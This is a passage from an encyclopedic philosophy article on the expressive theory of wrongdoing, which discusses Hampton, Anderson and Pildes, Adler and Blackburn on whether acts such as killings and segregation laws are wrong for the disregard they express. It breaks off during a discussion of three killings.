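# The Expressive Theory of Wrongdoing: Whether Acts Are Wrong for What They Show About Regard for Life

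## What it means to say an act is wrong for what it expresses

In moral philosophy, an expressive theory of wrongdoing holds that an act can be wrong at least partly because it expresses an attitude that people ought not to have toward others, such as contempt or indifference to whether a stranger lives or dies. Most people already judge some acts this way. They think it is wrong to spit at someone's feet, for example, even though it does little or no damage. Defenders of the theory apply the same reasoning to serious wrongs, where the harm alone might seem to explain why they are wrong.

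In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) compares two cases. In the first, someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you. In the second, they tread on it in "contemptuous disregard" of your existence, or out of a wish to injure you. The pain may be just as sharp in both, but in the second case you will generally feel a resentment that you would not feel in the first. You can complain of a sore hand in either case, but in the second you can also complain about how the other person regards you.

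Some acts injure people without hurting them physically. Strawson observed that in cases of deliberate rudeness, studied indifference or insult, the injury lies "mainly or entirely in the manifestation of attitude itself". Ordinary excuses also suggest that we care about the attitude an act shows. Someone who says "He didn't mean to" or "He was pushed" isn't denying that the victim was hurt, only that the act showed a lack of the goodwill we demand from one another.

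The victim may fairly resent the act, but it takes a further argument to show that the attitude behind it helps to make it wrong. Resentment is something a victim feels, and the lecture was directly aimed at the debate over free will and moral responsibility, as Bennett (2013) explains in *Retributivist Theories*. A sceptic could accept the example and still say that both people did the same wrong, and that one of them is simply a nastier person.

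### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the theory is that acts are wrong because of what they express. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argue that whether an act is right depends on whether it expresses the appropriate attitudes toward persons. Kauppinen (2014) makes an equally sweeping claim in *Hate and Punishment*, that wronging people is "a matter of enacting inappropriate or unfitting attitudes towards them". Others make the strong claim about a single kind of act. *Moral Complicity* traces the wrongness of going along with other people's wrongdoing to the disregard for the moral law that doing so expresses.

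In the weak form of the theory, what an act expresses is one of several features that can help make it wrong. Harm, broken promises and violated rights can each make an act wrong on their own, and a contemptuous attitude adds to the case against it.

Harm matters on both forms. Anderson and Pildes call it absurd to suppose that one could express proper regard for people while ignoring what happens to them, since disregarding the consequences is one way of failing to care. The two forms differ over why harm matters. On the strong form, it matters because anyone with the right attitude would try to prevent it. On the weak form, it can also matter directly. So if a careful person crushes someone's hand in an accident that no precaution could have prevented, they have done nothing wrong on the strong form, but they may have on the weak form.

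The strong form has trouble with crimes in which nobody in particular seems to suffer contempt, such as tax evasion. This is an awkward case for the American philosopher Jean Hampton, who thought that wrongdoers treat their victims as worth less than they are. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, quotes her as answering that evasion is wrong less because of the free-riding than because of what it "symbolizes about the worth of the victim". Dagger agrees with the verdict but notes that the argument can be reversed. If cheating the tax office counts as contempt, then a theorist who explains crime as unfair advantage-taking can say that unfairness is itself a form of disrespect, and so explain murder too. A deeper worry is that we may call tax evasion disrespectful only because we already think it wrong, in which case the disrespect doesn't explain why it is wrong. A defender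 of the strong form needs a way to identify the attitude without first assuming that the act is wrong.

The weak form, by contrast, risks claiming too little. Strudler, in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, considers the philosopher Simon Blackburn's question, "Why bother?" Many traditional theories, including those that look only at consequences, already condemn laws that unfairly stigmatise people, because stigma hurts. If the weak form says only this, it is not a new theory. The legal theorist Matthew Adler points out in *Expressive theories of law* that a utilitarian will agree that officials should say whatever satisfies the most preferences. That does not make the utilitarian an expressive theorist, because the words matter only for their effects. Even the weak form, then, must claim that a bad attitude can count against an act when its expression causes no further damage, as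 with an insult that nobody hears.

### Three views with similar names

The expressive theory of wrongdoing is different from expressivism about moral language, which is a theory of what people do when they say things like "stealing is wrong". Expressivists about moral language hold that the speaker voices disapproval of stealing, or something close to it, and does not describe a moral fact. The expressive theory of wrongdoing is about what the thief's act expresses, so someone who believes firmly in moral facts can accept it. The names are easy to confuse because Anderson and Pildes call their own position "expressivism", while Blackburn, whose question troubles them, is among the best-known expressivists about moral language.

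A second related view is the expressive theory of punishment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* credits a 1965 article by Joel Feinberg with winning wide acceptance for the point that punishment expresses condemnation of the offender. Some philosophers justify punishment partly on that ground. This theory concerns society's response to a crime and leaves open what made the crime wrong. Someone could think burglary is wrong only because of the loss and fear it causes, and still think that prison expresses condemnation. The two theories often appear together because Hampton combined them. On her account, the criminal's act makes a false claim about the victim's worth, and punishment denies that claim. Kauppinen also combines them, though he thinks she relied too heavily on the idea of a message.

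The last of the three is the claim that wrongdoers send messages to an audience. Expressing a state of mind means showing it, whether or not anyone is meant to notice. Communicating it also requires intending that others recognise it. Anderson and Pildes give the example of a shoplifter whose furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, though she does not want to communicate it. An expressive theory of wrongdoing requires only expression. A killer who hides the body and hopes that no one ever learns of the death has still shown how little the victim's life mattered to him.

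Experts have talked past one another on this point. Adler's sceptical article and Anderson and Pildes's defence appeared in the same law review volume under the same main title. Adler took expressive theories to be about linguistic meaning. Anderson and Pildes answered that they largely did not wish to defend that view. In his reply, Adler agreed and added that he had never meant to challenge theories about something other than linguistic meaning.

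### The working concepts

An act is pro tanto wrong when a weighty moral reason counts against it, even if other reasons outweigh that one. It is wrong overall when the balance of reasons goes against it. Breaking a promise to a friend is pro tanto wrong, but breaking it to drive an injured cyclist to hospital is not wrong overall. The weak form requires only that an act be pro tanto wrong for what it expresses, so an act that expresses something bad may still be the right thing to do.

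An act's wrongness is distinct from the agent's blameworthiness. A nurse who injects a poison because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial has arguably done something wrong, but nobody should blame her. Mason (2023), in a doctoral thesis, defines an act as wrong if it violates standards that the agent would be blameworthy for violating without a moral excuse. Kauppinen applies the distinction to hateful acts. He argues that someone who does not realise an act is hateful may have an excuse, but that this does not change what the act expresses.

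An agent intends a harm when she aims at it, either as her goal or as a means to her goal. She foresees a harm when she expects it only as a side effect. A judge who imprisons a father foresees hardship for his family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* notes that retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, do not count that hardship as punishment unless someone inflicts it on purpose. Foreseen harms still matter to an expressive theorist, because what someone is prepared to accept to achieve a goal can reveal as much about her regard for others as the goal does. Anderson and Pildes allow that a perfectly good goal may not justify an act whose unintended consequences ought to weigh decisively against it.

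Many theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so that holding a swimmer's head under water is worse than standing on the bank with a rope and not throwing it. This raises a particular puzzle for expressive theorists, because the same contempt can lead one person to drown a swimmer and another to let him drown.

Consequentialists judge acts by how good their results are. Non-consequentialists think that other things also count, such as rights, promises or the agent's reasons. Expressive theories are non-consequentialist, but they need not consist of a list of forbidden acts. Anderson and Pildes illustrate this with an example adapted from Christine Korsgaard. Staying away from your mother in hospital to avoid infecting her is permissible, and perhaps required. Staying away to spare yourself the unpleasantness is arguably wrong. A ban on a type of act cannot explain the difference,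 because both are the same type of act. The fault lies in treating unpleasantness as a reason not to visit your mother, although it is a fine reason not to watch television.

A consequentialist will reply that the results differ, because only the first mother avoids an infection. But if both visitors are contagious, and the second neither knows nor cares, then both mothers avoid infection, and the consequentialist can say that the callous visitor did the right thing for a bad reason. One of the main disputes about expressive theories is whether that reply is good enough.

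### How the theory took shape

Moral philosophers called for a certain regard toward persons long before the expressive theory had a name. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant required people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Anderson and Pildes read Kantian ethics as a demand for respect, and set it beside the ethics of care and virtue ethics, which call for love, concern, gratitude and other attitudes. On that reading, much of moral philosophy was already broadly expressive. In 1962, Strawson showed how much of ordinary life depends on the attitudes that people find in one another's actions.

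Hampton came to the subject through punishment. In 1984 she defended punishment as moral education for the offender. By 1988, in *Forgiveness and Mercy*, written with Jeffrie Murphy, she had moved toward retribution. According to Dagger, she did so because too many criminals are beyond educating and because the education theory neglects the victim. She also needed an account of what made crimes wrong. Herbert Morris had proposed in 1968 that criminals take an unfair advantage of people who restrain themselves. Hampton found this "odd, even disturbing" as a view of rape or murder, since decent people do not experience the laws against such acts as a burden they would love to throw off. She argued instead that crimes are wrong because they represent their victims as worth less than they are, which she called diminishment. She developed this idea most fully in *Correcting Harms Versus Righting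 Wrongs* (1992).

Two books published in 1993 extended the idea beyond crime. Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* explained what it is to value a person or thing in terms of the attitudes it makes sense to take toward it. Robert Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* argued that acts have symbolic utility, a value that comes from what they stand for rather than what they cause. Anderson and Pildes set out general principles for individuals and states in their 2000 article.

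Gero (2010), in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, draws the main contrast between these writers' theories. Hampton tied wronging to damage to the victim's value, or at least to how that value appears. Anderson and Pildes held that an act that expresses the wrong attitude wrongs its victim even if it does no such damage. Kauppinen later loosened the theory further by dropping the requirement that the bad attitude be a mistake about anyone's worth.

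### The questions a judge of an act must answer

Whichever version one prefers, judging an act by it means answering several questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What attitude does the act express? The agent's own account may be insincere or mistaken, and onlookers can misread what they see.
2. Does that attitude fall short of the regard that other people are due? Treading on a hand while rushing past shows less concern than stopping to look would have done, but not every lapse of attention is contempt.
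3. If it does fall short, is the act itself wrong, or is the agent merely open to blame for an act that was permissible?
4. If the act is pro tanto wrong, how much does that count when lives are at stake? A rescuer may despise the people he pulls from a fire.

The trodden hand is an easier case than many because it has one victim, who is present and in pain. A driver who speeds through a village to save two minutes puts everyone there at a small risk of death, but will most likely hurt nobody. An official who approves a slightly toxic product for sale to millions may have good reason to expect deaths without being able to say who will die, how or when. Both cases seem to involve regard for life, but it is much harder to say toward whom the driver or the official has shown too little of it.

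## Working out what an act expresses

To say that a speeding driver shows too little regard for the people he passes, we need a way of telling what his driving expresses. In their detailed account, Anderson and Pildes define expression as the way an action, a statement or any other means of expression manifests a state of mind, which may be a belief, mood, desire, attitude or character trait. For instance, a shrug may express indifference, and a swagger may express cockiness.

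### What expression is

An expressive act embodies a state of mind. If a father never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her, Anderson and Pildes say, he does not actually love her. If he did help her out of love, his help would make the love real. The act also makes the state of mind recognisable, to the agent as well as to others, though they may have to interpret it. If we see a man burning a piece of paper, we can't tell from that alone what he is expressing. But if the paper is his draft card, and he burns it at an antiwar rally where others are burning theirs, we understand that he is outraged at the draft. An act can express a state of mind well or badly; an infatuated man, for example, may court someone so awkwardly that he drives her away.

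Meaning well is not enough, because people can express an attitude badly. Anderson and Pildes describe an attitude toward a person as a set of dispositions to notice things about her, to respond emotionally, and to deliberate and act accordingly. A loving parent who sees a toddler poke a key into an electrical socket feels alarm and treats the danger as an urgent reason to step in. Expressing an attitude in action means acting on the reasons it gives, and Anderson and Pildes build their principles for action on this idea. By the same reasoning, a driver with regard for strangers' lives notices the children beside the road and treats their presence as a reason to slow down.

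Anderson and Pildes argue that an act can express a state of mind that the person acting does not have. A cheerful musician can play sad music, because the sadness is in the music itself. Lawmakers who feel no contempt for black citizens can still express contempt by denying them the vote, even if they do it only to please white constituents. A state of mind can also cause something that does not express it. Excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep does not express excitement.

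Expression also differs from communication, as the shoplifter with the furtive glances showed. Disaster rescue workers who choose to revive white victims first need not be sending anyone a message either. Anderson and Pildes illustrate the difference with an example about litter. If your neighbours casually toss empty beer bottles onto your lawn, they express disregard for you. If they dump the bottles there conspicuously to declare enmity, they also communicate an attitude and invite you to become their enemy. If the wind knocks over their bin and blows the bottles onto your lawn, the mess is the same, but nobody has expressed anything.

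### Four candidates for what fixes the meaning

These examples leave it unclear what gives an act its meaning. The father's help expresses love because he feels it, but the lawmakers express a contempt they do not feel. At least four things might determine what an act expresses: the agent's actual attitude, her reasons for acting, social convention, and the interpretation that makes best sense of the act in its public setting.

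A case from Strudler illustrates the differences. A naive legislature approves "separate but equal" schools for two racial groups. Its members feel no contempt for either group and believe they are respecting distinct cultural traditions. But the country has a racist history, and reasonable people will see the law as racist. We can extend the case by supposing that most citizens have given the matter little thought and regard separate schools as ordinary.

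If the agent's attitude fixes the meaning, the law expresses misplaced goodwill. This answer ties expression to what victims resent, which is how another person actually regards them. But it implies that the lawmakers who take away people's votes without hating them do nothing wrong. It also needs an account of how the attitude connects to the act. A man who despises his neighbour may return her lost purse because he is honest, in which case his contempt has nothing to do with what he did.

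If the legislators' reasons determine the law's meaning, we have to ask what they counted in its favour and what they left out. They took the preservation of traditions as a reason to separate children by race, and gave no thought to what separation would mean for the children of people the state had long oppressed. The law expresses thoughtlessness about those children, which is bad but falls short of contempt. This answer handles the case of the lawmakers who pander better. They treated winning votes for themselves as a good enough reason to take votes away from others, which shows how little weight they gave those people's standing, whatever they felt. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses "meaning" in a related way, for the significance that an agent's reasons have for other people.

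If convention fixes the meaning, the law expresses nothing objectionable, because hardly anyone in the country takes separate schools as an insult. Anderson and Pildes reject this answer. They write that, not long ago, Americans commonly accepted that a man could respectfully compliment a female colleague on her looks. Then the feminist movement suggested that the habit treated women as adornments and not as serious workers. If common opinion had settled what the compliments expressed, the first women to object would have been wrong. Convention does settle the meaning of some acts, such as wearing black to a funeral, and people can change such a convention if following it leads to deaths.

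Anderson and Pildes think that an act's meaning depends on how it fits with a community's other norms, practices and history. Members of the community may not have recognised the meaning, but they must be able to if they examine themselves closely enough. The compliments broke a norm that men took for granted among themselves, that one another's attractiveness was not a fit subject for business. They also belonged to a long tradition of keeping women out of responsible jobs. On this approach, the school law expresses contempt because racial segregation has served in that country to mark one race as inferior. It does so even though no legislator feels this contempt and few citizens have noticed it.

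Strudler admits a tension between looking for the wrong in the agent's mind and looking for it in the public meaning of her act. He thinks the agent's mind still matters because we can hold her responsible for an expressive act only if her intentions are suitably connected to it, and because those intentions are evidence of what the act means.

The reasons a person acts on seem to be the best guide to her regard for life. Regard for life is how much weight she gives to other people's lives in deciding what to do, and we learn that weight from the reasons she acted on and the reasons she ignored. Public interpretation is then a way of working out those reasons when she hides or misunderstands them. The drawback is that the naive legislature is guilty only of thoughtlessness on this view, and Anderson and Pildes want to be able to say something worse about it.

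### How public meaning departs from intention

Anderson and Pildes hold that people are accountable for the public meaning of their actions, and they describe three ways that meaning can differ from what the agent had in mind.

People may express attitudes unintentionally when they act thoughtlessly. Teenagers who blare a car horn late at night may intend only to call a friend, but they express a lack of consideration by not treating their neighbours' peace and quiet as a reason to stop. People may also not know a convention. A visitor from another culture may express disrespect by not shaking someone's hand, without knowing that the gesture matters. Finally, people may not notice their own attitudes. A reviewer who struggles to imagine that a novelist could be sophisticated may interpret his book in ways that make him look simple-minded, and never realise that she holds him in contempt.

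The host has the least to complain about. The visitor who ignores his hand may still respect him fully, and once the host learns of the misunderstanding, he has little left to resent. The teenagers and the reviewer did fail to give someone the consideration he was due, and learning what they intended does not remove his complaint. Strudler applies similar reasoning to a drunk driver who kills someone. The driver may express disrespect for human life by neglecting it, without acting on any principle of disrespect.

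In another of Anderson and Pildes's examples, a white guest arriving at a hotel fails to notice a black man's business suit and briefcase, takes him for a valet, and hands him his car keys. The guest sincerely protests that he meant no offence, but Anderson and Pildes hold that he has insulted the man anyway. The insult does not depend entirely on public meaning, though, since the guest assumed that any black man at a hotel entrance must work there.

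The people affected by an act do not settle what it expresses either. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), black residents challenged a barrier that closed a white neighbourhood to through traffic, where most of the drivers were black. They testified that the barrier insulted and humiliated them, but the US Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose and held that it did not violate the Constitution. Anderson and Pildes take no position on whether the court got the facts right, but they accept that a person's sense of insult is evidence of what an act means and does not determine it.

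### Natural and conventional meaning

If convention fixed the meaning of every act, a society could make murder respectful by agreeing to regard it that way. This would defeat Hampton's theory, since diminishing a victim should not stop being wrong because society approves. She therefore borrowed a distinction from the philosopher of language H. P. Grice.

Vogt (2021), in *The Natural Meaning of Crime and Punishment*, explains Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning with his example of a bus bell. Three rings mean that the bus is full, but only because of a convention, so their meaning is non-natural. Natural meaning needs no convention, as when dark clouds mean rain.

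What a gift expresses depends on custom, as with the bell. Vogt observes that a bouquet expresses gratitude here but could be a threat in some distant culture. He reads Hampton as thinking that crimes are different, in that they necessarily express a low estimate of the victim's moral worth. This view is appealing because a robber who shoots a shopkeeper for the money in the till has put the money above the shopkeeper's life, whatever the local customs are.

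However, philosophers disagree about what natural meaning is, and both of the main readings create problems for Hampton. According to Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, one thing naturally means another if it is "a sure enough indication of it". But just as clouds do not mean rain if no rain is coming, a killing does not mean contempt if the killer has none. A doctor who ends a dying patient's life at the patient's request, for example, may think very highly of him. Natural meaning would then vary from one killing to another, even though it would not vary between cultures.

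Vogt treats natural meaning as a logical relation. He argues that anyone who accepts the concept of a right must accept that violating a person's rights denies her freedom, even if she never finds out, as when someone secretly photographs her naked. This would give crimes the same meaning everywhere, but we would need to know which acts violate rights before we could say what they mean. That makes it hard to see how their meaning could explain why they are wrong.

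Gero instead reads Hampton as saying that social rules determine what acts express. Hampton's theory may need both meaning that depends on social rules and meaning that doesn't. Spitting at someone's feet is an insult only where people treat it as one, but the robber can value the money in the till above the shopkeeper without any such custom.

### Adler's objection and the replies

In his sceptical article, Adler first asks whether laws have meaning as language does, or in some other way, as dark clouds "mean" rain. He directs his objection at linguistic meaning. An act has this kind of meaning if the agent uses a convention for performing speech acts, or if she intends to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that intention.

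Adler argues that linguistic meaning has no basic moral relevance. Koppelman (2001) sets out the argument in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*. Adler begins with a simple moral theory on which only the satisfaction of preferences counts. He then adds other accounts of what makes results good, constraints on how people may pursue good results, and finally specifically political principles. An act's meaning does not count in itself at any stage. On this view, an inferior legal status harms people only if it damages their self-respect, social standing or access to good things, and it may damage none of them.

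Anderson and Pildes reply that Adler confuses expression with communication. In their view, he treats acts without a communicative intention as meaningless, though such acts can express a great deal. He also makes it seem, they argue, as though words alone were enough to express condemnation. If a judge told a vicious criminal that his crime was horrific and that the state condemned him for it, but then let him go, the public would think the judge did not mean it.

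Anderson and Pildes add that Adler looked for expression in the wrong place. He searched a list of moral considerations such as welfare and desert, but an expressive theory is about how people take those considerations into account. They compare his argument to denying that multiplication matters in mathematics because it is not on a list of the types of numbers. The comparison rebuts Adler's method, but it gives no positive reason to care what acts express.

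In his rejoinder, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler accepts the distinction between having linguistic meaning and expressing an attitude, but denies that it undermines his argument. The shoplifter's glances express an attitude without having linguistic meaning, while the words "I promise to buy the car" have linguistic meaning but need not express any attitude. Adler points out that, with one possible exception, Anderson and Pildes never claim that linguistic meaning matters in itself. His conclusion therefore stands, but it leaves open whether the attitude an act expresses can help make it wrong.

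Koppelman tries to show that it can. He imagines a racist and anti-Semitic king, Rex, who stamps "BLACK" or "JEW" on people's papers and fines them for walking in the park. Nobody else in the kingdom shares his views. A private fund repays the fines and compensates the victims for any distress. Their self-esteem is intact because they despise Rex. Koppelman believes they still have a complaint, because people deserve recognition from one another and from the state. He traces this idea to Rousseau and Hegel, and says that Adler left it off his list.

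Koppelman also retells a story that Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, liked to tell about himself. Some tourists wandered into the justices' private lift, saw a black man, and asked him for the first floor. Marshall pretended to operate the lift, and enjoyed their confusion when they realised who he was. Koppelman argues that the tourists wronged Marshall even though he suffered no distress. If they had not, he asks, why should they have felt embarrassed or apologetic?

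These cases make it plausible that an insult can be wrong without doing further damage. They do not show that public meaning matters on its own, because Rex does despise his subjects, and the tourists did assume that a black man in a lift must be there to serve them. To test public meaning separately, we need a case like the naive legislature, in which the act looks contemptuous but nobody feels contempt. Koppelman remarks that Anderson and Pildes seem to care about public meaning mainly for what it reveals about the agent.

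### Blackburn's doubts about expressive harm

Blackburn largely agrees with Anderson and Pildes about which decisions are objectionable, but he doubts that anyone needs the idea of expressive harm to explain why. On their definition, a person suffers expressive harm when someone treats her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her. Blackburn objects that the noisy teenagers have no principle about their neighbours and are at fault for what they failed to consider. If they are acting on any principle, it is something like greeting friends as loudly as possible.

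Strudler thinks Blackburn's point does not undermine Anderson and Pildes's view, since they never said that people commit expressive wrongs only by acting on vicious principles. That seems right, but the point still affects how we should investigate an act. With the teenagers, we should look for something they overlooked rather than for hidden malice.

A more serious doubt is that an act can accord with a principle that did not guide it. Kant's shopkeeper gives a child the right change, as honesty requires, but he does it out of self-interest. Every act accords with any number of principles that the agent does not hold. Blackburn points out that his own morning coffee fits a rule that tells him to have a coffee or else shout racist insults. So even if an act is just what a contemptuous person would have done, that proves very little about whether the agent was contemptuous.

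Groups make the problem worse. Blackburn takes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a board of three will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. The members judge one paper as follows.

| Member | Original? | Important? | Scholarly? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

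If the board votes on the paper as a whole, it rejects the paper unanimously, even though for each requirement, a majority thinks the paper meets it. If the paper is about the philosopher Jacques Derrida, its author may conclude that the board considers work on Derrida unimportant, when two of the three members consider it important.

Blackburn also accuses Anderson and Pildes of contradicting themselves about groups. They follow the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that a group has a belief only if its members have openly committed themselves to it. Yet they also say that a legislature may not know what attitude its law expresses. Strudler answers that people can commit themselves to something they misunderstand. If you say that Amsterdam is ugly, and I mishear you and endorse your assertion, I have arguably committed myself to a view I do not hold. Koppelman's simpler solution is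 to drop the requirement of joint commitment. He argues that if a law would not have passed without the legislators' racism, it should not matter whether they acted together or each voted out of his own prejudice.

Blackburn proposes a stricter test for reading an act, which he calls Credibility. We may attribute a goal or principle to a group if there is no credible way the group could rationally stand by its open declarations without also accepting it. Finding the best explanation is not enough. If one explanation of a decision has a probability of 0.2 and eight others have a probability of 0.1 each, the likeliest is still four times as likely to be false as true.

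Lastly, Blackburn asks what the language of harm adds. We can say that the teenagers broke a norm requiring them to consider their neighbours, without also saying that they harmed anyone. The norm may exist because inconsiderate or demeaning behaviour tends to cause ordinary injuries. Speed limits likewise exist to prevent injuries, but the police need not show that a speeding driver made anyone less safe on a particular occasion. A consequentialist who thinks in terms of rules can therefore condemn an insult that nobody hears. Blackburn leaves open whether some attitudes are impermissible even if they do not tend to cause harm.

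Strudler replies that such a consequentialist would have to consider seriously whether segregation laws might produce the best results, and that merely taking this possibility seriously expresses contempt for the victims. This goes too far, because a judge may examine an argument for segregation carefully in order to refute it. Strudler's objection would be stronger if it were that the consequentialist would have to call stigmatising people under some rule right if it produced the best results.

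### Common errors in reading an act

People often make the mistake of accepting the agent's own explanation. A state government may say that it flies the Confederate flag to remember the dead. Blackburn suggests finding out whether it has rejected, or never considered, other memorials that would honour the dead without suggesting approval of slavery or secession. In general, we can ask whether the agent passed up a less offensive way to achieve the stated purpose that would have been no more trouble.

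Suspicious observers make the opposite mistake of inferring a hidden purpose from a result that happens to suit it. The remedy is to list the innocent explanations and see whether any is believable. Blackburn imagines a club that excludes everyone living south of a river, who are black, and admits those living north of it, who are white. Nobody has ever mentioned race. If nothing the club does could sensibly depend on which side of the river people live, he thinks we may conclude that the rule is racially motivated. A football club that exists to serve its own neighbourhood would have a more believable explanation. He is more cautious about inferring a hidden purpose when a town council allows Christian displays on public land at Christmas, since it may only be continuing a tradition that most residents like.

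We can also easily overlook what the agent believed at the time. The teenagers with the car horn may have thought it was New Year's Eve and that all the adults were out celebrating too. Before calling someone inconsiderate, we should ask whether a considerate person with the same beliefs might have done the same thing.

Readers of old books often apply the conventions of the wrong period. Blackburn notes that some of Mark Twain's language may have expressed liberal views on race in the nineteenth century but strikes many people today as racist. Someone who wants to know what Twain thought should go by what his words publicly meant in his own day. A school deciding whether to teach one of his books has more reason to consider what the words mean to its pupils.

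People can profess an attitude without expressing it. Anderson and Pildes imagine a well-meaning state that puts up signs reading "Jews are welcome here" at public toilets. By drawing attention to the visitors' religion, the signs may express embarrassment at their presence. The same can happen where lives are at risk. Factory managers may cover the walls with posters about putting safety first, but whether they stop production to repair a broken machine guard is better evidence of their regard for the workers.

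## Judging whether the attitude falls short of the regard owed to a life

Suppose we learn that the factory managers kept the machine running because they had a large order to finish by Friday and repairing the guard would have taken two days. We then know what they put first, but to criticise them for it we need a standard for how much the workers' safety should have counted. Anderson and Pildes ask whether the agent's goal was a good enough reason for the act. Hampton asks whether the act represents its victim as worth less than he or she is. The two tests usually lead to the same conclusion about killing, though not always for the same reason.

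### Whether the goal is a good enough reason

According to Anderson and Pildes, an expressive theory of action has to specify which attitudes people should have and require them to express those attitudes adequately. Some attitudes are optional. You don't have to befriend your neighbour, and it would be irrational to do so if he were evil. Other attitudes, such as respect for persons, are compulsory. Their basic principle, E, is to "act in ways that express the right attitudes toward persons".

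Expressing an attitude in action means acting on the reasons it gives, so Anderson and Pildes translate E into rules of the form R: take, or do not take, goal G as a reason for doing A. For example, one such rule requires parents to take their children's needs as reasons to look after them, and another forbids citizens to take the subordination of a racial group as a reason to classify people by race. If we aren't sure what the rule should be, we can ask whether someone with the right attitudes toward people would accept G as a reason to do A.

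The hospital example from earlier shows how R works.

| What the person does | Why | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids visiting her mother | To avoid infecting her | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Avoids visiting her mother | To spare herself unpleasantness | Arguably wrong |
| Avoids watching television | To spare herself unpleasantness | Permissible |

According to R, the daughter is at fault only for treating her own discomfort as a reason to stay away, since neither staying away nor avoiding unpleasantness is wrong in itself.

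Finding fault with the daughter's reason does not settle what she should do. Anderson and Pildes point out that if she is contagious, she still should not visit, because she has an obligation not to endanger her mother. Her reason for staying away should then be to protect her mother.

According to Anderson and Pildes, E governs how people pursue goals that they have for other reasons. It does not set a goal of filling the world with expressions of respect. Rules of grammar similarly govern how people speak, whatever they want to talk about, without requiring anyone to produce as many correct sentences as possible. A benevolent daughter visits her mother to comfort her, and would miss the point if she went in order to express benevolence.

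A case from Strudler shows why this matters. A judge thinks that a racial segregation law may be unconstitutional but fears that striking it down will provoke unrest and cause more stigma in the long run. E limits what the judge may do now. If it instead set a goal of reducing the total contempt that people suffer, he might uphold the law. In Strudler's view, a judge who is willing to stigmatise some people to protect others from stigma fails to respect the people he sacrifices.

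So far, R covers only what the agent does and what she is trying to achieve, but many deaths are unintended consequences of what she does. The factory managers don't want anyone to lose an arm, and an injury wouldn't help them finish the order. Anderson and Pildes amend R in a footnote to cover such cases, so that a goal is an acceptable reason for an act only if no unintended consequence ought to weigh decisively against it.

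Any account of regard for life needs this amendment. Finishing an order is a good reason to run a machine, but it is wrong to run it for that reason while knowing that it may well maim someone. With the amendment, the managers may take the order as a reason to run the machine only if the danger to the workers is not a decisive reason against running it.

The word "decisively" leaves a lot to judgement. Anderson and Pildes say that the consequences that matter are those that would arouse the rational concern of someone who cares about the people affected. This is enough to condemn managers who give the workers no thought, but not to settle how small the chance of injury must be for a caring manager to accept it for the sake of two days' production.

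### Whether the act represents the victim as worth less

Hampton starts from the Kantian idea that all people have equal worth because they are human. Gero uses Hampton's analogy with the Book of Kells, a medieval illuminated manuscript, to explain how this idea leads to an account of wrongdoing. Because the book is so valuable, only some ways of treating it are appropriate. We might say that it is entitled not to be burned. Someone who deliberately burns it denies that entitlement, and so denies the book's value, on which the entitlement rests. Hampton thinks wrongdoers do the same to people. They ignore what a person is entitled to, which denies her worth and makes her appear worth less than she is.

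Hampton calls this diminishment and distinguishes it from degradation, which would be a real loss of worth. On her Kantian view, nobody can degrade another person. If a jeweller labels a diamond as glass, customers may think less of it, but the stone is the same. Likewise, a murderer can treat his victim as worthless without reducing her worth.

A wrongdoer can diminish someone without meaning to. As Kauppinen notes, a pickpocket is not trying to lower anyone's value. But he puts his own wants above what his victim is entitled to, which represents him as the more important of the two. Dagger quotes Hampton as saying that retribution is about "denying a false claim of relative value". The comparison matters because few criminals think their victims have no value at all.

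Hampton distinguishes harm from "moral injury", the damage that diminishment does. By harm she means a setback to a person's well-being, such as damage to her body, mind, plans or property. Moral injury is damage to her worth, and Gero explains that it comes in two kinds. The realisation of her worth is damaged when she cannot do or have what it entitles her to, and the acknowledgement of her worth is damaged when other people come to believe she lacks it.

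In Hampton's example, a white farmer burns a black farmhand and his four sons to death. He takes away their lives and their control over their own bodies, both of which their worth entitled them to. He also encourages others, and even the victims, to believe that they lacked that worth. Gero adds that if the farmer had instead spat on them in front of a crowd, he would have done them little harm but could still have badly damaged the acknowledgement of their worth.

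Secret killings are a problem for this account. If a man kills a hermit whom nobody knew and buries him in the woods, no one is left with a false belief about the hermit's worth. Hampton can say that the hermit suffered the other kind of moral injury, because he lost his life. But Gero doubts that this kind fits her theory, since losing what you are entitled to seems more likely to cause the appearance of low worth than to result from it. This moral injury is also hard to distinguish from the plain harm of dying. Anderson and Pildes avoid the problem because their view requires only that the killer acted on a reason that no one with proper regard for the hermit would have accepted.

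### Three killings

A nephew poisons his aunt to inherit her house. He fails Anderson and Pildes's test because nobody with the right attitude toward her would count a house as a reason to kill her. He fails Hampton's test because he treats his own enrichment as more important than her life. He fails both even if he is fond of her and cries at her funeral, since his fondness did not stop him from treating the house as enough reason to kill her.

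Killing out of misguided love is harder to judge. A husband learns from a doctor that his wife has an incurable illness that will become very painful. He adores her and can't bear the thought of her suffering, so he kills her in her sleep without telling her the diagnosis. She would have wanted the year she had left. He was trying to do what was best for her, and Anderson and Pildes think we express love and respect largely by pursuing what is good for people. But they add that the means must be compatible with caring about people in the right ways. As Strudler says, respect is at its core respect for a person's autonomous choice, so the husband failed to respect his wife, though he loved her, when he hid the truth and didn't let her decide.

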